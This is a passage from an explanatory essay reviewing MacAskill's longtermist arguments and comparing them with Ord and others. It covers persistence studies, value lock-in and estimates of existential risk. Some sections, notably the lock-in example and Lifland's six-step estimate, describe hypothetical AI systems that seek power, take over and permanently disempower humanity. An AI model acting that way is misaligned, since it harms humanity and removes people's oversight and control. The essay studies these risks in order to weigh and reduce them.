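MacAskill recaps the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In his example, one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and makes sure that all military and police systems obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check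 that they have kept to their goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of interpreting a text as judges must today.

Lock-in would also make delays matter much more. If Britain had abolished slavery 300 years later, in 2133, and lock-in had come before then, the delay might have become permanent. If there were a one-in-ten chance of lock-in during those centuries, and it were certain to preserve slavery, contingency would again be about 0.1. Both assumptions are generous, since technology might have developed more slowly in such a world and whoever controlled the AI might have opposed slavery. Still, under these assumptions MacAskill can accept Plant's figure of 300 years and think abolition mattered enormously for the far future. But abolition then no longer provides independent evidence that people can shape the far future, because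 its importance depends on a forecast about AI.

### What persistence studies show

Economists have looked for long-lasting effects more systematically in persistence studies, which test whether places or peoples with different histories still differ today. An earlier draft of MacAskill's book discussed some of their findings, including lasting harm from the slave trade. After critics attacked the methods, he commissioned a review from the researcher Jaime Sevilla, and then left the findings out because he was not confident enough in them.

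Sevilla's *Persistence* (2023), the current version of the review, reports "moderate evidence" of lasting effects, but the strength of the evidence varies a good deal between the seven papers. The strongest correlation is between long exposure to the medieval Western church and individualism today. It holds even among children of immigrants growing up in Europe, which suggests that families pass something on, although the method cannot separate culture from genes. The paper behind this finding has no natural experiment to show that the church was the cause.

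Another paper, which links the slave trade to mistrust in Africa, does use a natural experiment. Slavers took more people from groups near the coast, so if distance from the coast affects trust only through the slave trade, the paper can use that distance to isolate the trade's effect. Sevilla's extension of the analysis supports this finding, but the effect is no longer statistically significant if he leaves out respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, who make up a quarter of the sample.

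Sevilla pools the papers and finds that a historical difference of one standard deviation goes with a modern difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.11 in the analyses designed to isolate causes. He calls the pooling very naive. The economist Morgan Kelly is more sceptical of the field. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so maps of two unrelated traits can easily appear to match. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly finds that correcting for this tends to widen the margins of error substantially in studies that compare places at one time. He also finds that methods meant to isolate causes generally do no better than simple correlations. Hans-Joachim Voth, co-author of one of the seven papers, defends the field in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, concluding that persistence is real and that researchers should now study when it breaks down.

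The most important question for longtermism is whether effects stay constant or fade. Sevilla finds too little evidence to answer it, and the longest span in his sample is about 1,500 years. The studies give some support to the claim that values can outlast the people who first held them, but almost none to the claim that effects can last a million years.

### Fading and washing out

Most actions leave little lasting trace, according to the philosopher David Thorstad in *The scope of longtermism*. Fifty years after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

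Thorstad concludes that for most actions, the probability of long-term effects falls faster than their value grows. If an effect ten times as valuable is a hundredth as likely, it contributes only a tenth as much to expected value. If it is a fifth as likely, it contributes twice as much, and the largest effects dominate. Longtermists need cases like the second, which Thorstad thinks are far less common.

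He also argues that possible benefits and harms often cancel out. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but even now nobody can easily say whether for better or worse. Where evidence is this thin, a forecaster should start by treating good and bad effects as equally likely and let a forecast change that view only slightly. In one model that Thorstad uses, the forecaster multiplies the forecast by

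D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

where the prior variance measures how widely the forecaster expected true effects to vary, and the noise variance measures how unreliable the forecast is. If the noise variance is 99 times the prior variance, D is 0.01, and a forecast of a million lives saved shrinks to 10,000.

Thorstad criticises strong longtermism, but he allows exceptions to his criticism. One is the Space Guard Survey, for which the US Congress paid $70 million and which has mapped about 95 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and Thorstad assumes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected one would cause human extinction. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected life saved if 10 trillion future lives are at stake, but his inputs give about $42,000. With Newberry's Earth-bound estimate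 of 100 trillion lives, the cost is about $4,200, close to the several thousand dollars per life that Thorstad quotes for the best short-term programmes. With Newberry's larger estimate, it is far less than a cent. Extinction largely avoids Thorstad's objections because it is permanent and most people think they know whether it is bad.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how quickly the effects of our actions would have to fade for short-term work to be the better choice. For him, an action makes a lasting difference only if the better state it produces persists and the worse state would have persisted without it. Bringing abolition forward by 300 years fails the second condition, because slavery would have ended anyway.

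Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Pandemic research would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2 in 100 trillion, on his cautious estimate. Later events, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* calls exogenous nullifying events, could erase the difference the research made. For example, a second catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. If such events have a constant yearly probability r, the chance that the difference survives for t years is about e^(−rt).

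In the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135, meaning that nullifying events happen less than once every 7,400 years on average. But this assumes that humanity settles space, so that the value at stake grows with the cube of time. Tarsney also considers a humanity that stays on Earth, and then allows for uncertainty about which model and which numbers are right. The case for longtermism still looks strong on expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and MacAskill sets aside cases of that kind.

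### Is this century special?

The case for the third premise is much stronger if the present is unusual. Plant suspects special pleading, since people always seem to think their own time is special. He points out that MacAskill himself argued against the idea that we live at a uniquely pivotal time in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* MacAskill says in a note to *What We Owe the Future* that the article opposes only the claim that this is the most influential time ever. He thinks there is a very strong case that it is an enormously influential one.

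Longtermism does not require the present to be the most influential time in history. MacAskill supports his claim that our time is unusual with evidence from economic growth. The world economy has grown quickly for only about 250 years, and it cannot keep doing so for long. At 2 per cent a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, a larger number than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fast growth shows that the period is unusual, but the period is also influential only if some decisions made now have lasting effects.

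MacAskill now replies, in the 2025 Forethought essay, that past upheaval is a poor guide to the future. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Values have changed partly because people die, cannot fully control what their successors believe, and face new technologies and rivals. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely or copy themselves, and could design citizens who agree with them. Once people have discovered every important technology, no new invention would upset the existing order.

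A government could gain permanent control in stages. If it were secure for ten years, it could use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such steps cover more than a million years. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence has about a 17 per cent chance, and at 99 per cent per step it has about an 84 per cent chance. The argument therefore works only if rulers become and remain very reliable at holding on to power.

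MacAskill also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and he gives roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so people who fear a takeover for the sake of the far future already believe they can tell a better civilisation from a worse one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that judgement but refuse to compare futures shaped by different human powers.

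This is a good answer to the claim that nothing except extinction can last. It answers Thorstad's point about cancellation less completely, because a permanent change is worth aiming for only if people can tell whether it would be for the better. That is easiest to judge in extreme cases. MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, so preventing a permanent dictatorship looks good on almost any view. It is much harder to tell which constitution, or which way of dividing up the stars, would be best over a million years.

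In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that the case for working to improve the future "stands or falls with how compelling the concrete actions one can take are". He describes his own suggestions as potential actions that nobody has yet vetted deeply.

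## How the book differs from "The Precipice" and other longtermist works

"What We Owe the Future" differs from most earlier longtermist writing because MacAskill wants to improve the future as well as ensure that humanity has one.

### From Parfit to Ord

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought losing the last 1 per cent would make a far greater difference than losing the first 99. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead.

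In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the concern from extinction to existential risk, which also covers disasters that leave people alive, such as a permanent global tyranny. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", he argued that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing should care much more about reaching the stars safely than about reaching them soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them ten million years late would waste less than 1 per cent of what they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of it. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi quote Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

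Beckstead had a broader aim in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. His original, wider definition of "trajectory change" included modest but lasting improvements as well as escapes from catastrophe. Bostrom replied that many sufficiently good civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track". If he is right, humanity only has to get through the dangerous period in reasonable shape, and modest improvements made now will hardly matter in the end.

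Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is closer to Bostrom's work. The title is Ord's name for the period that began with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when humanity's power to destroy itself began to exceed its wisdom. He expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because people will either learn to control the risks or succumb to them. Most of his book is about what those risks are, how large they are and how to reduce them, while MacAskill gives them one of his book's five parts.

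### Two sets of estimates

The table compares Ord's estimates with the ones MacAskill gives in the notes to What We Owe the Future. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| | Ord, 2020 | MacAskill, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 (17%) | – |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | about 3% (takeover) |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | – |
| End of civilisation, apart from AI takeover | – | 0.1–1% |
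| Value lock-in | – | over 10% |
| Stagnation | – | 35% |
| The future if humanity avoids catastrophe | about even odds of something close to the best | under 1% of the best, in expectation |

Ord's and MacAskill's risk categories do not match exactly. Ord's estimates cover the next 100 years, while MacAskill's stop at 2100. Neither lock-in nor stagnation has to be an existential catastrophe, because lock-in could preserve good values and a stagnant society could start growing again. MacAskill's figures for AI takeover and the end of civilisation add up to between 3 and 4 per cent, about a fifth of Ord's total. But Ord also counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a fair comparison would add to MacAskill's total the chance of a very bad lock-in, which MacAskill does not estimate separately.

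The AI row has a similar problem. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned" covers. It might include only systems that seize power for themselves, or also obedient systems that help a tyrant take over, a case MacAskill would probably treat as lock-in. Ord remarks that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, but MichaelA doubts this because the real uncertainty seems much wider. Even a threefold error could lower Ord's 1 in 10 to about 3 per cent, which is MacAskill's figure.

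MacAskill writes that he puts the risks from AI and engineered pathogens "a bit lower" than Ord does. Ord puts the risk from pathogens at 1 in 30 (over 3 per cent), while MacAskill's figure for every danger except AI takeover is at most 1 per cent, so their estimates for pathogens differ at least threefold. MacAskill worries more than Ord does about war between great powers. He also worries more about bad human values becoming permanent than about an AI takeover.

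Ord revisited the risks from his book in a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thinks existential risk from climate change has fallen, partly because emissions are well below the worst path and partly because scientists have narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. The last arms treaty between Russia and the US was due to expire in early 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it.

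For both pandemics and AI, he sees some changes that lower the risk and others that raise it. Researchers developed Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so the difficulty is now getting them to act on those values, but the largest companies in the world have started racing to build these models.

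### Survival against improvement

Ord and MacAskill disagree most about how good the future will be if humanity survives. The hundredfold advantage that MacAskill claims for trajectory changes follows from his low expectations. If *v* is the expected value of a surviving civilisation, as a fraction of the best feasible future, survival gains *v* and improvement gains 1 − *v*:

gain from improvement ÷ gain from survival = (1 − *v*) / *v*

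If Ord's even odds mean that *v* is about 0.5, the ratio is 1. At MacAskill's 0.01 it is 99, and it grows as *v* falls. This is the main reason he avoids the phrase "existential risk" and treats survival and improvement as separate goals.

The formula starts from certain extinction, but both men think humanity will probably survive. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) allows for this by writing expected value as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century and F is the value of the future if we do. Removing all the risk would gain (1 − S) × F, and perfecting the futures in which we survive would gain S × (1 − F). The table gives the second gain divided by the first. The top row uses Ord's estimates, and the others are MacAskill's illustrations.

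| S | F | Improvement ÷ survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 |

Even on Ord's numbers, improving the future could do five times as much good as removing every risk to survival. MacAskill says his own views are close to the second row's 0.8 and 0.1. On those numbers, just raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

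He adds an argument from the economist Philip Trammell that the futures we save may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent. But if people prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they save is only 1.9 per cent. Saved futures can also be better than average. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, they would make a takeover more likely but would also let survivors create more value. MacAskill thinks the first effect is probably stronger.

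All these ratios compare the gain from solving one problem completely with the gain from solving the other completely. They don't measure how easy either problem is to solve. If the ratio is 36, a given sum does more good when spent on improvement than on survival only if the share of the improvement gap it closes is more than 1/36 of the share of the survival gap it would close. At Ord's ratio of 5, the first share must be more than a fifth of the second.

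MacAskill thinks tractability is the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or fund research on AI safety. Rules for settling space or for the rights of digital beings usually need many governments to agree, and some people will oppose them out of self-interest. New research fields also take years to produce results, and superintelligent AI might arrive first. But he thinks work on improvement is perhaps 10 to 100 times more neglected. He was also once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on the risk of AI takeover, and now thinks he was wrong.

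### Is the best future hard to reach?

MacAskill's large ratios depend on *v* being small. He thinks the best futures are a narrow target, and that people may not aim at it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who rules the world. Even if there are moral truths to discover, the dictator might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them so as not to change his mind. If different groups divide up space and only some of them use their share well, the future could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal.

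Following Maxipok can then lead to bad decisions. In one of their examples, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent worse. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government, because the principle is based only on the chance of catastrophe.

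One reply in the comments on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, is that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had, so they already count as existential catastrophes. This makes part of the dispute about how to define the term. A permanent tyranny is both a lock-in and an existential catastrophe, but the world government in the example is only a lock-in, since it reduces the future's value by just a twentieth.

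A more serious problem for MacAskill is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. A hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth seems close to ideal, but if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, that paradise is worth almost nothing next to the best future, since humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. During *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett, MacAskill admitted that he did not find it easy to accept that such a paradise would be worth so little. He compared a guaranteed paradise limited to the solar system with a gamble that had a 90 per cent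 chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a paradise twenty times as large. If value grows with size, the gamble is worth twice as much (0.1 × 20 = 2), but taking it seemed wrong to him. He called the whole area "a mess" and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that a limit on goodness would not be enough to defend Maxipok, because badness seems to have no similar limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If the best future is only slightly better than a happy solar system, even a tiny chance of an enormous hell could make survival bad in expectation. This is a good objection to caring only about survival, but it does not show that *v* is below 1 per cent. A reader who thinks a happy solar system would be nearly ideal has good reason to put *v* much higher.

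### Lifland's criticism

In a 2022 review, the forecaster Eli Lifland accused MacAskill of underestimating AI. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 35 per cent, against MacAskill's 3. He reached that figure by estimating six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms them at tasks important for gaining power | 80% |
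| They have strong incentives to deploy it | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
| This destroys most of the future's value | 95% |

Multiplying these together gives about 35 per cent. The result is sensitive to the inputs, and Lifland said he could see himself ending up anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. Joseph Carlsmith, who devised the six steps, originally estimated 5 per cent and later raised his estimate to above 10 per cent.

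Lifland put the chance of stagnation at only 5 per cent, while MacAskill put it at 35 per cent. Lifland thought there was an 80 per cent chance of AI that transforms the economy by 2100, and a 25 per cent chance of stagnation without it. He inferred from MacAskill's figures only about a one-in-three chance of such AI, and about a 52 per cent chance of stagnation without it.

Lifland also preferred *The Precipice* as an introduction for people who might work on these problems, because Ord puts his risk estimates in a table, while MacAskill puts most of his in an endnote. Lifland worried that readers who joined the movement through MacAskill's book would feel misled when they found that most people there consider AI the top priority. In online comments that Lifland quotes, MacAskill had explained that much of the book was for people who doubt that anyone can improve the long-term future at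 all, and that ranking the priorities would take several more books. MacAskill had also said he thought most existential risk came from AI, which readers of the main text could easily miss.

Lifland was less certain about the question that divides Ord and MacAskill. He leaned towards Ord but gave humanity only a 15 per cent chance of reaching the best possible future if it avoids catastrophe. If other futures are worth little by comparison, the ratio of improvement to survival is about 6.

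### What MacAskill has changed since

MacAskill has since moved much closer to Lifland's view of how soon advanced AI might arrive. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "really changed my view on AI timelines" and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities advance extremely fast, followed by technology in general. On that view, a long stagnation this century seems much less likely than it did in 2022.

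MacAskill's estimate of the danger from AI has changed less. In later online comments, he put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. He is more pessimistic about what follows, and expects people to waste much of the future's potential even if AI systems do what their makers intend. In the book he said he did not know whether faster AI development would be good or bad. He now wants to slow the intelligence explosion, although he leans towards thinking that faster progress before it is mildly good, since society would recognise the problem earlier.

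In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought extinction at least as likely. Some of the disagreement came from the debate's definition of extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author on two of the *Better Futures* essays, put the chance of extinction this century well below 1 per cent because AI systems would probably survive us and would count as intelligent life. The campaigner Greg Colbourn thought such systems would probably not matter morally, and put the chance that AI wipes out the biosphere at about 90 per cent unless governments halt its development. MacAskill suggested asking instead about a point of no return, such as a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of technology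 ever evolves again. He put the chance of that at 1 to 5 per cent.

His work has followed these views. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists 2026 papers on an international project to build AGI, a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, and the character of AI systems. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he argues that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single builder.

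### How much priority should the future get?

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", first circulated in 2019, Greaves and MacAskill argue mainly from the number of people who could live in the future. Suppose the best programmes for people alive today save a life for $5,000, so that $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, as Newberry estimates for Earth alone, spending the $1 billion on preventing extinction would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by 1 in 500 million. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that are best for the far future.

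They then argue that people ought to choose those options. They say that when so much is at stake, ordinary reasons to favour oneself or people alive now are too weak to justify a much worse choice, unless the better one requires serious wrongdoing or an extreme sacrifice.

Thorstad and Tarsney question the first step, doubting that anyone can know that $1 billion would lower the risk by even that much. Readers who think morality leaves people fairly free to favour the present will resist the second. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Thorstad and Jacob Barrett, includes the paper. MacAskill needs neither step in full, because he argues in his book only that the future should get much more attention than it does now.

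Plant doubts that this weaker claim changes much in practice. Pandemics, wars and AI are dangerous to people alive today, which is already a reason to work on them. By the time he wrote his review, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and advanced AI seemed "a very present concern". He also suspects that if longtermists stick to actions that look robustly good now, as MacAskill advises in chapter 10, their priorities will not differ radically from everyone else's.

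On survival, one of MacAskill's later calculations supports Plant. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, MacAskill calculates that a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to them. Tremlett doubts that a figure designed for much smaller decisions can be applied to one this large. But even a much lower figure would justify a great deal of spending on pandemics and AI safety without counting future people.

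Plant's objection is weaker against the priorities MacAskill has added since. Hardly anyone alive today has a stake in who will control distant star systems, so there is little reason to work on that now unless the far future matters a great deal. Longtermism would change what people do in this area, but this is also the area where they have the least evidence that their efforts will work.
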